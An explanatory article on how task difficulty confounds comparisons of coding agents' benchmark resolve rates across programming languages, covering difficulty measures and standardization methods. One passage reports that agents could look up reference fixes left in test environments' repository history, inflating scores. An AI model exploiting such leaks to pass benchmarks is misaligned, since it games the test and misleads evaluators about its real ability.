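# Adjusting for task difficulty when comparing coding agents across programming languages

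## The raw language gap and why task difficulty distorts it

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project through a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and instructions and runs it in a loop. Researchers compare coding agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of programming tasks, and usually score them by resolve rate, the share of tasks for which the agent's code change passes the required tests. The best-known early benchmark, SWE-bench, contains only Python projects. Later ones cover Java, Go, Rust, C++ and other languages, and the same agent often scores quite differently from one language to the next.

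The raw language gap is the unadjusted difference in resolve rate between tasks in two languages. It is a poor guide to how well an agent handles each language, because most benchmarks use different tasks for each one. Go tasks come from Go projects and Rust tasks from Rust projects, so one set may be harder than the other. Several statistical methods try to adjust for this, which raises the questions of how much of the gap remains and what the remainder means.

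### How an issue-fixing benchmark works

SWE-bench and related benchmarks take their tasks from past issues and pull requests on GitHub, a site where developers host and discuss code. A user describes a bug or missing feature in an issue, and a developer later submits a pull request, a code change that resolves it. For each task, the benchmark's makers take a snapshot of the repository (the project's files) from just before the fix. The agent receives the issue text and this snapshot, and edits the code. It does not receive the gold patch, which is the original human-written fix, excluding its tests.

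Two groups of tests then determine the outcome. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old snapshot and pass once the gold patch is applied, so they check that the agent has fixed the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the gold patch, so they check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. The agent has to pass every test in both groups. *SWE-Nexus* (2026), a benchmark that also gives partial credit, describes a patch that passed 128 of 141 scoring points and still counted as unresolved. SWE-bench's public leaderboards use this strict rule and rank agents by the percentage of tasks they solve.

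Kabir Khandpur followed this procedure to build SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine languages, none of them Python. Before admitting a task, Khandpur ran the pull request's new tests without the fix, dropped the task if they passed, then applied the gold patch and ran the tests again. Khandpur also dropped about 30% of the candidate repositories because they would not build locally or took too long to build or test, and removed issues that were vague or whose tests would reject valid solutions. The remaining tasks tend to be small, well-defined repairs, and the median gold patch changes ten lines. These steps check that each task is fair, but they don't make tasks equally hard across languages.

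### The gaps in 2025 and in 2026

The early figures date from spring 2025 and are now out of date. Khandpur reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model running in the SWE-agent scaffold, resolved 63% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks checked by human reviewers, and 43% of SWE-bench Multilingual, a raw gap of 20 points. ByteDance Seed's *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) found a far wider gap. With the MopenHands scaffold, the same model resolved 52.2% of the Python tasks, while its rates in seven other languages ranged from 2.2% on TypeScript to 21.9% on Java.

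Some of that second gap comes from the scaffold. ByteDance's team adapted three scaffolds designed for Python to the other languages. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran in MSWE-agent instead of MopenHands, its TypeScript rate rose from 2.2% to 11.2% and its Python rate fell from 52.2% to 45.8%. The gap between the two languages shrank from 50 points to 35 with no change in the model or the tasks.

Scores have since climbed close to the ceiling. The newest result on LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Multilingual* page is 96.6%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That leaves about ten of the 300 tasks unsolved. Even if all ten were Go tasks, the model would still have resolved about three quarters of the Go set, so there is little room left for a language gap like the one in 2025. The closest current comparison with Python uses two scores for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic reported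 89.5% on Multilingual in July, and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) leaderboard lists it at 97.0% on the Python tasks. The gap is 7.5 points, though Vals AI and Anthropic used different scaffolds.

Results by language are harder to find for the latest models. The most useful recent set is from *Claw-SWE-Bench*, in which Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) ran eleven models in one scaffold, OpenClaw, on the 300 Multilingual tasks plus 50 Python tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The table shows two of those models beside Khandpur's figures from 2025.

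| Language | Tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 (%) | Claude Opus 4.7, 2026 (%) | GPT 5.5, 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 42 | 31.0 | 61.9 | 61.9 |
| Ruby | 44 | 43.2 | 68.2 | 70.5 |
| PHP | 43 | 48.8 | 76.7 | 74.4 |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 43 | 34.9 | 81.4 | 79.1 |
| C and C++ | 42 | 28.6 | 71.4 | 81.0 |
| Java | 43 | 53.5 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| Rust | 43 | 58.1 | 88.4 | 93.0 |
| All of the above | 300 | 42.7 | 76.3 | 78.0 |
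| Python | 500 in 2025, 50 in 2026 | 63 | 82.0 | 78.0 |

The gap between Python and the other languages combined has disappeared for GPT 5.5, which resolved 78.0% of both (39 of 50 Python tasks and 234 of 300 others). But the gap between Go and Rust remains. It was 27 percentage points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and is 31 for GPT 5.5, and all eleven models that Zheng and colleagues tested did worst on Go. In *SWE-Trail*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in a smaller model they had trained, with 124 billion parameters. Averaged over three training runs, it resolved 37.3% of the Go tasks and 75.2% of the Rust tasks. The agreement among these agents is weaker evidence about Go than it seems, because they all attempted the same 42 Go tasks, from only five repositories, and would agree just as well if those tasks happened to be hard.

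Zheng and colleagues also found that the Multilingual test environments still contained the project's later history, including the reference fixes, so an agent could look up the answer. The Python environments did not have this leak. Removing the later history lowered Claude Opus 4.7's Multilingual score by 8 points and Kimi 2.6's by 5. The table's 2026 columns come from cleaned environments, but any Multilingual score from an uncleaned one may be too high, which would make the raw gap to Python look too small.

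Other benchmarks rank the languages differently. In *SWE-Nexus*, the average resolve rate was lowest on JavaScript (12.7%) and highest on Java (37.1%). In *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026), where the tasks are large restructurings of existing code, the best model scored only 34.6% on Java, compared with best scores of 48.3% on Python and 63.6% on Rust. If these gaps reflected only fixed properties of the languages, Java would not rank highest in one benchmark and near the bottom in the other. The benchmarks used different models and scaffolds, which accounts for some of the difference in ranking, but the tasks are also a likely cause.

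### Difficulty as a confounder

A confounder is something that differs between the groups being compared and also affects the outcome. Task difficulty is a confounder whenever one language's tasks are harder than another's.

Suppose an agent is equally good in languages A and B, resolving 80% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones in each. The benchmark has 100 tasks per language, with 75 easy and 25 hard in A, and 25 easy and 75 hard in B. The agent resolves 60 + 10 = 70 tasks in A and 20 + 30 = 50 in B. This 20-point raw gap comes entirely from the mix of tasks.

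Real benchmarks can be just as lopsided. Annotators for *Multi-SWE-bench* estimated each task's human fix time, meaning how long a skilled developer would need to resolve the issue, and tasks estimated at an hour or more are labeled hard. Only 45 of the 500 Python tasks are hard (9%), compared with 241 of the 356 JavaScript tasks (68%). An agent equally good at both languages would still do worse on the JavaScript set if it resolved fewer of the tasks with long fix times, as agents generally do. Difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole gap between languages, though. A third of the Go tasks are easy, not far below Python's 39%, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet in MopenHands resolved only 7.5% of the Go set.

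The kind of work can also confound a comparison. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) has 202 tasks in 13 less common languages, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 81.5% of them at the first attempt. About two thirds of the tasks involve building core features, which is a different job from fixing a small, well-described bug, so it would be a mistake to blame the languages for the gap between this score and a Python score in the high nineties. In *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026), where agents write tests that reproduce a bug, Python was the only language above the overall average in every configuration, but the paper suggests that the low C++ scores may be partly due to the particular C++ tasks.

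The adjusted language gap is the difference that remains after tasks are comparable on chosen difficulty measures. In the simplest case, with difficulty levels *d*, it is

$$G_{\text{adj}} = \sum_d w_d \,(p_{A,d} - p_{B,d})$$

where *p* is the resolve rate in each language at level *d*, and the weights *w* describe the mix of tasks at which the comparison takes place. The surviving share is the adjusted gap divided by the raw gap. For the invented agent the adjusted gap is zero under any weights, and so is the surviving share.

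If the agent is actually worse in B, resolving 75% of easy B tasks and 20% of hard ones, its total in B drops to 33.75% and the raw gap grows to 36.25 points. With A's mix of tasks, three quarters of them easy, the adjusted gap is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 20 = 8.75 points, a surviving share of 24%. With B's mix, it is 16.25 points, or 45%. Both answers are correct, and they differ because the agent's weakness in B is greater on hard tasks. A surviving share therefore means little without the task mix used to calculate it.

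The share also need not lie between zero and one. Khandpur raised the possibility that the Multilingual set had harder tasks in some languages, and checked this roughly by counting the lines each gold patch changes. Rust patches were longer than average, yet Rust had the highest resolve rate. If tasks with longer patches are harder, adjusting for length would widen Rust's lead and push the surviving share above one. The share is undefined when the raw gap is zero, as it is between Python and the other languages for GPT 5.5, even though an opposite difference in difficulty could be masking a real language effect.

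The scale matters as well. Many of the adjustment methods work in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Whether the language gap is closing depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 5, the gap between Verified and Multilingual fell from 20 percentage points to 7.5, but in log-odds it rose from 0.81 to 1.33. The 2025 figure of 0.81 is the difference between a 63% resolve rate on Verified, which has log-odds of ln(0.63/0.37) = 0.53, and a 43% rate on Multilingual, which has log-odds of −0.28. The trends differ because log-odds stretch out differences near 0% and 100%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed about one and a half times as often on Multilingual as on the Python tasks, while Opus 5 fails three and a half times as often. The Opus 5 gap is also uncertain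 because it is based on only about 15 failures in Python and about 32 in other languages, so a handful of tasks with faulty tests would shift it noticeably.

### Three things "language effect" can mean

Even a perfect adjustment needs a target, and people who talk about a language effect have at least three different ones in mind.

The cleanest meaning of the language gap is how performance would change if the same task came in another language. Contest-style programming puzzles come close to measuring this, because a puzzle stays the same whichever language the solution is in. *Multi-LCB* (2026) poses such puzzles in twelve languages. The model GPT-OSS-120B scored almost the same in Python (71.1%) and Rust (70.5%), while Qwen3-235B dropped from 74.0% to 47.7%. Issues in real repositories rarely allow this comparison. For example, a memory-management bug in the C code of the database Redis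 has no natural Python equivalent.

A team deciding whether to use an agent on its Go code probably cares about how the agent does on typical Go tasks compared with typical Python tasks. If Go projects tend to produce harder issues, adjusting for difficulty would remove information the team wants. The raw gap would then be the right number, but only if the benchmark's tasks were typical of each language. Khandpur chose from the most-starred repositories and kept the ones that built and ran quickly. In *Multi-SWE-bench*, 272 of the 356 JavaScript tasks come from a single project, the web framework Svelte. Neither selection seems representative of ordinary work in a language.

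The remaining meaning is relative strength, or whether an agent does better in a language than its general level would suggest. Measuring this involves comparing two agents on the same tasks, so much of the difficulty cancels out. In the results of Zheng and colleagues, GPT 5.5 beats Claude Opus 4.7 by 9.5 points on C and C++ and loses to it by 4 points on Python, so its relative advantage in C and C++ is 13.5 points. That figure comes from net differences of only four C and C++ tasks and two Python tasks, with a single run per model. The contrasts in *SWE-Bench ProMax* are much larger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 63.6% of the Rust tasks and Kimi-K2.5 only 18.2%, while on TypeScript Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 53.6% and Gemini-3-Pro resolved none. The paper suggests that differences in training data may be the reason. This kind of comparison can show that Rust suits one agent better than another,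 but not whether Rust is hard for agents in general.

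## Measures of task difficulty and whether they mean the same in every language

An adjusted language gap is only as reliable as the measure of difficulty used to adjust it. Researchers mostly use five measures: the number of lines the gold patch changes, the number of separate places it changes, the number of files it touches, the size of the repository, and the human fix time. Statisticians call such a measure a covariate when they use it in an adjustment.

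A difficulty covariate should rank tasks correctly within each language, and a given value should mean the same difficulty in every language. The number of changed lines, for example, could rank tasks correctly within both Python and Rust even if a ten-line change were harder in one than in the other. Most of the evidence on difficulty measures comes from Python tasks alone, so it can't show whether their values are comparable across languages.

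### What each measure counts

Three of the measures count the changed lines, hunks and files in the diff, which lists the differences between the old code and the new. A hunk is a block of neighboring changed lines, separated from the next block by unchanged code. Suppose a patch replaces two lines with three in one file, adds a line further down the same file, and adds four lines together in a second file. The patch then has ten changed lines (eight added and two deleted), three hunks and two files.

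More lines mean more code to get right, and more hunks mean more places to find and keep consistent. A fix that spans several files usually requires some understanding of how those parts of the project work together. The results in *Multi-SWE-bench* fit this explanation. In all three scaffolds, resolve rates fell as the number of files rose, and in most cases agents resolved tasks with patches over 600 tokens (words or fragments of code) about half as often as tasks with patches under 200.

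All three measures cover the repair but not the search for the fault, even though a one-line fix can follow a day of debugging. Repository size, a count of the files or lines of code in the snapshot, is meant to capture the search, since a larger project has more places where the fault could be. Human fix time covers the whole job in principle, but it is someone's estimate rather than a measured time.

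### How well the measures predict results in Python

*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) reports the largest test of these measures, on 45,769 tasks from 1,553 repositories, mostly in Python. A single agent, the model Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands scaffold, had attempted each task 4.8 times on average. It solved about half the tasks on every attempt, a third on none, and the remaining 17.7% on some attempts but not others.

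They computed 63 features for each task and dropped nine that largely duplicated others. Of the 54 remaining features, 13 describe the gold patch, 14 describe the repository (such as its number of files and directories and how deeply they nest), and 27 describe the issue text, including its length and its ambiguous pronouns. They then trained statistical models on 80% of the tasks to predict whether the agent would solve a task at least once, and tested the predictions on the other 20%.

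Their main score is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple meaning. Pick one task the agent solved and one it didn't, both at random. AUC is the probability that the model gave the solved task the higher predicted chance of success:

$$\text{AUC} = P(\hat{p}_i > \hat{p}_j \mid i \text{ solved},\ j \text{ unsolved})$$

The AUC is the share of pairs, each with one solved and one unsolved task, in which the model gives the solved task the higher predicted chance of success. A tie counts as half. If three solved tasks have predicted chances of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unsolved tasks have 0.6 and 0.2, there are six pairs. The model orders five of them correctly, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

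| Features | Number | AUC with boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Issue text only | 27 | 0.599 |
| Repository only | 14 | 0.839 |
| Patch only | 13 | 0.846 |
| Patch and repository | 27 | 0.861 |
| All | 54 | 0.863 |

Logistic regression, which gives each feature a fixed effect on the log-odds of success, reached only 0.750 with all 54 features. Boosted trees combine many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before, so a feature's effect can level off or depend on another feature. Difficulty evidently doesn't rise in a straight line with patch size. One of the strongest joint effects in the boosted model was between the number of hunks and the number of top-level directories in the repository.

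The three most influential features were the number of deleted lines, the number of hunks and the average distance between hunks. Higher values of each made success less likely. The issue text mattered little overall, but a text feature was among the five largest influences for 70% of tasks with a predicted chance of success near the average, compared with 7% of the hardest tasks.

The 0.863 is probably somewhat too high. Al-Haque and Johnson assigned individual tasks to the training and test groups, so tasks from one repository could end up in both. With about 29 tasks per repository, a model could learn which projects the agent does well on and recognize them by their file and directory counts. In addition, at least 36,000 of the tasks come from SWE-smith, a collection of artificially generated bugs, while the rest come from real code changes. If artificial bugs are easier for the agent,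 any feature that distinguishes them from real ones will look like a good measure of difficulty. This could partly explain why patch features and repository features score almost the same separately and barely better combined.

A more demanding test suggests that difficulty depends more on the patch than on the repository. Lee, Jung and Nam (2026), in *DARE*, defined a task's difficulty as the share of agents that fail it. They predicted this from 151 features for 2,594 Python tasks in four groups, training on three groups and testing on the fourth each time. The rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was between 0.48 and 0.62, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. Features of the code change correlated best with actual difficulty, at 0.41, compared with 0.03 for features of the surrounding repository. The two studies measure slightly different things, because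 the repository features in *DARE* include the history of changes and the dependencies between files. In addition, 2,294 of its tasks come from only 12 repositories, which leaves little variation between repositories to detect. Still, repository size looks like a much less reliable measure of difficulty than the structure of the patch.

Lee and colleagues also give some reassurance about relying on a single agent. They took 125 agents that had attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and split them into two groups in four ways: by model provider, scaffold, submission date and overall score. In every split, the two groups ranked the tasks similarly, with correlations from 0.81 to 0.92. The correlation was highest for the split by date, so Python tasks that were hard for older agents have mostly stayed the harder ones. Still, some results may be specific to one agent. Al-Haque and Johnson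 point out that the importance of directory counts may reflect how their agent searches for files.

Applying the results to other languages is riskier. Some of the features are specific to Python, such as the number of Python files changed, and even a general feature can indicate a harder task in one language and an easier one in another. In *Multi-SWE-bench*, longer issue descriptions went with lower resolve rates in Python and higher ones in Go. According to ByteDance, some issues are long because the problem is complicated, and others because the writer says exactly where the fault is. An adjustment fitted to Python tasks that treats long issues as hard would correct the Go results in the wrong direction.

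### Long patches and hard tasks

If patch size measured difficulty equally well everywhere, languages with larger patches should have lower resolve rates. One benchmark shows just that. Sonwane, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniCode*, combined the three patch measures into one score:

$$\text{complexity} = \text{files} + \text{hunks} + \frac{\text{lines}}{10}$$

In one study, the average gold patch scored 7.1 for complexity in Python, 19.2 in Java and 47.6 in C++. All five models tested in the SWE-agent scaffold did best at fixing bugs in Python and worst in C++. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, resolved 56.4% of the Python tasks, 31.2% of the Java tasks and 19.6% of the C++ tasks. The researchers concluded that patch complexity is a meaningful stand-in for difficulty.

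The match between languages is weak evidence, because three languages can be ranked in only six ways and all five models attempted the same tasks. The agents also had a budget of $2 per task, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 often used up on Java and C++ before producing a patch. The comparison within each language is more convincing. The Java tasks that DeepSeek-V3.1 solved had an average complexity of 6.5, against 26.5 for the ones it didn't solve. In C++ the figures were 9.2 and 54.3.

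In SWE-bench Multilingual, by contrast, the Rust tasks have long patches and the highest resolve rate. Patch length is also a poor predictor of resolve rates for individual projects. In Khandpur's results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved none of the five tasks from Babel, a JavaScript project where the median patch changes two lines in one file. It resolved four of the seven from axum, a Rust project where the median patch changes 64 lines in four files. These samples are tiny, but a good measure of difficulty across languages should predict resolve rates better than this.

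Widening Rust's lead to adjust for its longer patches is correct if tasks with longer patches are harder, but a mistake if Rust changes simply take more lines for the same amount of work.

Some languages need more code than others for the same task. Rosetta Code is a website where volunteers post solutions to the same programming tasks in many languages. In *A Comparative Study of Programming Languages in Rosetta Code*, Nanz and Furia (2014) compared eight of these languages in pairs. For each task solved in both languages, they counted the lines in the shortest solution in each, excluding blank lines and comments. Java programs were typically 2.8 times as long as Python programs, C programs 2.9 times, Go programs 3.0 times and C# programs 3.6 times. Java, C and Go programs were about the same length as one another, as were Python and Ruby programs. The study doesn't cover Rust, C++, JavaScript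 or TypeScript. It also measures small complete programs, and the ratios may be lower for patches, which can rely on declarations already in the project.

A threefold difference in code length between languages is enough to make an adjustment for patch length misleading. Suppose a job that takes 10 lines in Python takes 30 in Go, and an agent is equally good in both languages, resolving 80% of small jobs and 40% of jobs three times as large. Among tasks with 30-line patches, the Go tasks are small jobs and the Python tasks are large ones, so the agent resolves 80% of the Go tasks and 40% of the Python tasks. Go's 40-point lead comes entirely from the length of Go code. If the raw gap favors Python, the same error would make the adjusted gap too small or even reverse it. The language itself causes the extra length, which is a reason to be cautious about adjusting for length at all.

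Real patches differ in length by more than this. The table shows averages from *Multi-SWE-bench*, grouped by human fix time. The last three columns all cover tasks estimated to take between 15 minutes and an hour.

| Language | Lines, 15 minutes or less | Lines, 15 minutes to 1 hour | Hunks, 15 minutes to 1 hour | Files, 15 minutes to 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.0 | 14.1 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
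| JavaScript | 4.7 | 15.5 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Java | 12.4 | 36.2 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| C | 16.4 | 36.7 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Go | 26.6 | 49.6 | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| TypeScript | 8.3 | 74.3 | 8.8 | 4.3 |
| Rust | 318.7 | 113.6 | 10.6 | 3.7 |
| C++ | 25.2 | 204.2 | 7.6 | 3.3 |

For tasks of 15 minutes to an hour, Java and C patches are both 2.6 times as long as Python patches, and Go patches are 3.5 times as long. These ratios are close to the ones from Rosetta Code. If the fix times are comparable, most of the extra length is there because these three languages need more code for the same job, and it doesn't make the tasks harder.

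The same explanation doesn't work for TypeScript, which is JavaScript with type annotations. Its patches are nearly five times as long as JavaScript's at the same fix time, a gap that annotations can hardly explain. The choice of projects is a likelier cause. Of the 224 TypeScript tasks, 174 come from Material UI, a library of interface components, where the average patch changes 331 lines in 12 files. A language's average can therefore mostly reflect a single repository.

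The figures are strangest for Rust, where the tasks that annotators thought a developer could finish within 15 minutes change 319 lines on average, nearly three times as many as the tasks they expected to take up to an hour. ByteDance attributes this to developers making the same small change in many places, which supports the view that a long Rust patch needn't be hard. A few very large patches may also be inflating the average. The 14 tasks from ripgrep, a text-search tool, average 1,605 changed lines, while Khandpur reports a median of 44 for the two ripgrep tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual.

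The *OmniCode* score has the same problem because it includes line counts. Applied to the Rust averages, it gives about 42 for the tasks of 15 minutes or less and 26 for the tasks of up to an hour, so it wrongly rates the quicker tasks as harder. Its ranking of Python, Java and C++ is more robust. Dividing the Java and C++ line counts by three, to allow for longer code, lowers their scores to about 13 and 30, but Python's 7.1 is still the lowest. The C++ tasks in that benchmark are probably harder than the Python ones, though by less than the original scores indicate.

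The numbers of hunks and files vary less across languages than the number of lines does. For tasks of 15 minutes to an hour, the average number of lines differs by a factor of 14 between the lowest and highest language, hunks by a factor of four and files by a factor of three. But languages have different rules and conventions for dividing code into files. C and C++ programmers usually declare a function in a header file and define it in another, so changing its inputs touches both. Java requires each public class to have its own file. A small change can therefore touch more files in these languages than in Python.

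The choice of tasks matters here too. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) kept only bug fixes in Active-SWE, the benchmark described in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Proactive Bug Fixing without Issue Reports*. The average number of files per patch barely differs across its eight language groups, from 1.7 to 2.2, but the average number of hunks ranges from 3.0 in PHP and Ruby to 12.2 in Rust. Python was one of the harder languages for agents, even though its patches average only 3.3 hunks. The task also differs from fixing a reported bug, since agents receive a list of files to check and no issue text. Most of the difficulty may therefore lie in noticing the bug, which can be hard even when the patch is small.

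One possible fix is to rank patches within each language, so that a Rust patch counts as long only if it is long for Rust. This corrects for wordy languages, but it also gives every language the same spread of ranks, which hides any difference in average difficulty between them. Lee and colleagues faced a similar problem when they ranked difficulty separately within each group of Python tasks. They restored the differences between groups by using the results of two agents that had attempted all the groups. That method doesn't work for comparing languages, because an agent's results in Rust reflect both the difficulty of the tasks and its skill in Rust.

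### Repository size

The relative size of two repositories depends heavily on the unit of measurement. In *Multi-SWE-bench*, the TypeScript project Material UI has a hundred times as many files as the C compression library zstd (27,632 against 276), but only about six times as many lines of code (699,000 against 120,000). Neither unit is obviously right. The number of files affects an agent that lists directories, but an agent that searches for a phrase may not be affected by either count.

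ByteDance's team averaged the resolve rates of nine models in each repository and found that the rates generally fell as the number of files or lines grew. Java was an exception, with several large libraries that had high resolve rates. A clearer pattern came from language entropy, which measures how evenly a repository's code is split among several languages:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here *p* is the share of the code in each language. A project written entirely in one language has an entropy of zero, and repositories with low entropy typically had higher resolve rates. Gson, a Java library with almost no code in other languages, is one of these. Low entropy may partly explain the Java exception, though well-organized code and good documentation could have the same effect.

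Repository size also varies little among tasks from the same repository, and many benchmarks have only a few repositories per language. In *Multi-SWE-bench*, 397 of the 428 Go tasks come from GitHub's command-line tool. Adjusting for repository size there would mostly compare this one project with projects in other languages, and couldn't separate the effect of its size from the effects of its other characteristics.

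### Human fix time

Fix time avoids the problem of wordy languages because it is in the same unit everywhere, and a repetitive 300-line change can count as 15 minutes of work. It also tracks agents' results well in Python, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet in MopenHands resolved 72% of the easy tasks, 45% of the medium ones and 11% of the hard ones. Its weakness is that it depends on the people who estimate it.

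For *Multi-SWE-bench*, ByteDance hired 68 annotators through outsourcing and assigned them to languages according to the amount of work. Each had at least two years of experience in the language and received an hour of training. Two annotators labeled each task independently, then reviewed each other's answers and settled on one label. They chose from four time ranges: up to 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and four hours or more. ByteDance calls the lowest range easy, the next medium, and the top two hard.

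These ranges are so wide that a hard task could take an hour or a week, so two languages can have the same share of hard tasks even if the hard tasks in one take longer. The average hard patch changes 56 lines in Python and 807 in TypeScript. Some of that difference is due to longer code and the choice of projects, but the hard tasks in both sets are unlikely to take the same time.

Different groups of annotators may also mean different things by 15 minutes. A Rust developer may allow for slow compilation, or may be more experienced than the average Python developer and expect to finish sooner. The Python labels come from a different project, SWE-bench Verified, whose guidelines ByteDance's annotators followed. Every comparison between Python and another language in this data therefore assumes that two groups of annotators applied the same standard.

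It is hard to tell from patch sizes whether difficulty labels mean the same thing in JavaScript and TypeScript. The hard JavaScript tasks have patches of 92 lines, 10 hunks and 4.5 files on average. The medium TypeScript tasks are nearly the same size, at 74 lines, 9 hunks and 4.3 files. The JavaScript annotators may have been more pessimistic, which would help explain why they labeled 68% of their tasks as hard. Or the work may really have taken longer, since most of those tasks come from Svelte.

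Agents' results give slight support to the fix-time labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in MSWE-agent resolved 3.7% of hard JavaScript tasks (nine tasks), which is much closer to its 3.1% on hard TypeScript tasks (two) than to its 9.1% on medium TypeScript tasks (eight). But these counts are small, and the agent may have been worse at JavaScript. Item response models provide a fuller check on the labels because they estimate difficulty from many agents' passes and failures.

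ByteDance had 14 experienced engineers write reference answers and confirm that the annotations for each language were at least 80% accurate. That figure covers the whole questionnaire, which also asked about the clarity of the issue and the coverage of the tests, so the fix times alone could be more or less accurate. The paper doesn't report how often the two annotators agreed before they compared answers. The check could reveal where annotators disagreed with the engineers, but not whether the engineers themselves judged Rust and Java by different standards.

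Even random labeling errors make two sets of tasks look more alike in difficulty than they are, so an adjustment based on the labels removes too little of the raw gap. Suppose 20% of the tasks in language A and 60% in language B are truly hard, and annotators mislabel 20% of hard tasks as easy and 20% of easy tasks as hard. The labels will show 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% hard tasks in A and 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% in B, a difference of 24 points instead of 40. If one language's annotators are consistently more pessimistic than the other's, the adjustment can remove too little or too much.

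## Comparing tasks of similar difficulty: strata, matching and weighting

The most direct way to adjust for difficulty is to compare easy Java tasks with easy Python tasks and hard ones with hard ones. With a single difficulty measure, this takes only a table and some arithmetic. With several measures, analysts pair up similar tasks or give some tasks more weight than others. Flaws in the difficulty measures affect all of these methods, and none of them works unless both languages have tasks of similar difficulty.

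### Standardizing by difficulty level

Direct standardization is the method demographers use to compare death rates between countries with different age structures. The analyst divides the tasks into strata, which are groups at the same difficulty level, and finds the agent's resolve rate in each stratum for each language. The standardized rate for language *L* is then

$$P_L(w) = \sum_d w_d \, p_{L,d}$$

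where *p* is the resolve rate at level *d* and the weights *w* add up to one. Both languages get the same weights, so a difference in task mix can no longer produce a gap. The difference between the two standardized rates is the adjusted language gap.

*Multi-SWE-bench* reports resolve rates by difficulty level, using annotators' estimates of how long a human would take to fix each issue. It doesn't standardize its results, so the figures here are new calculations from its tables. They cover Claude 3.7 Sonnet in MopenHands in early 2025 and are meant as a worked example, not a guide to current models.

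| Difficulty | Python tasks resolved | Java tasks resolved | Gap (points) | Share of Python tasks | Share of Java tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 139 of 194 (71.6%) | 13 of 27 (48.1%) | 23.5 | 38.8% | 21.1% |
| Medium | 117 of 261 (44.8%) | 15 of 65 (23.1%) | 21.8 | 52.2% | 50.8% |
| Hard | 5 of 45 (11.1%) | 0 of 36 (0%) | 11.1 | 9.0% | 28.1% |
| All | 261 of 500 (52.2%) | 28 of 128 (21.9%) | 30.3 | 100% | 100% |

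The Java set has three times Python's share of hard tasks. To find how the agent would have done on Java tasks with Python's mix, apply the Java rates to the Python counts:

$$\frac{194 \times 48.15\% + 261 \times 23.08\% + 45 \times 0\%}{500} = \frac{93.4 + 60.2 + 0}{500} = 30.7\%$$

Java's gap to Python falls from 30.3 points to 21.5 (52.2 − 30.7), which is 71% of its original size. The other 8.8 points come from Java's larger share of hard tasks.

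Applying Java's mix of task difficulty to Python instead would lower the agent's Python rate from 52.2% to 41.0%. The gap to Java's 21.9% would then be 19.1 points, or 63% of the unadjusted gap. The two results are close because the gap is nearly the same on easy and medium tasks. They still differ somewhat because the gap on hard tasks is only half as large, and Java's mix gives those tasks more weight.

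### Why the choice of mix matters so much

The other languages vary much more. The table shows how much of each language's gap to Python remains after adjusting for difficulty, first using Python's task mix and then the language's own.

| Language | Resolve rate (%) | Raw gap to Python (points) | Surviving share, Python's mix | Surviving share, own mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 21.9 | 30.3 | 71% | 63% |
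| JavaScript | 5.1 | 47.1 | 77% | 38% |
| C++ | 14.7 | 37.5 | 84% | 67% |
| C | 8.6 | 43.6 | 94% | 71% |
| Go | 7.5 | 44.7 | 96% | 80% |
| Rust | 15.9 | 36.3 | 98% | 82% |
| TypeScript | 2.2 | 50.0 | almost 100% | 83% |

With these labels, difficulty explains less than a third of the gap in every language when the comparison uses Python's mix of difficulty levels, but more than 60% of JavaScript's gap when it uses JavaScript's own mix.

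JavaScript's surviving share of 38% doesn't show that the agent was nearly as good at JavaScript as at Python, because the share could not have been higher than 44%. Annotators labeled 68% of the JavaScript tasks hard, and the agent resolved only 11.1% of hard tasks even in Python, so JavaScript can't fall more than 11.1 points behind on hard tasks. With JavaScript's difficulty mix, the agent's Python rate would be 22.8%. An agent that failed every JavaScript task would therefore have an adjusted gap of 22.8 points and a surviving share of 44%.

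Python's mix has the opposite problem, because reweighting can't raise an agent's total by much in a language where it fails almost everything. This is why TypeScript's share is almost 100% and Go's standardized rate rises only from 7.5% to about 9%.

Rust's surviving share is 98% for a different reason. The Rust tasks are labeled harder than the Python tasks, and switching to Rust's difficulty mix would lower the agent's Python rate from 52.2% to about 46%. But switching to Python's mix raises its Rust rate by less than a point, so the agent can't have done much better on the Rust tasks labeled easy than on the harder ones. This fits the patch sizes in the Rust data, where the tasks with the shortest fix times had the longest patches. When labels barely predict success in a language, adjusting for them changes little, so the surviving share is high whether or not difficulty caused the gap.

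It is useful to report, alongside the surviving share, the number of tasks the agent resolved in a language divided by the number it would have resolved at its Python rates. Demographers call this indirect standardization. The agent resolved 28 Java tasks against an expected 52 (53%), 18 JavaScript tasks against 81 (22%), and 5 TypeScript tasks against about 98 (5%). This ranking makes more sense than the one by surviving share with each language's own mix of tasks, which puts JavaScript ahead of Java. The ratio still depends on the difficulty labels, but the low ceiling on hard tasks doesn't compress it.

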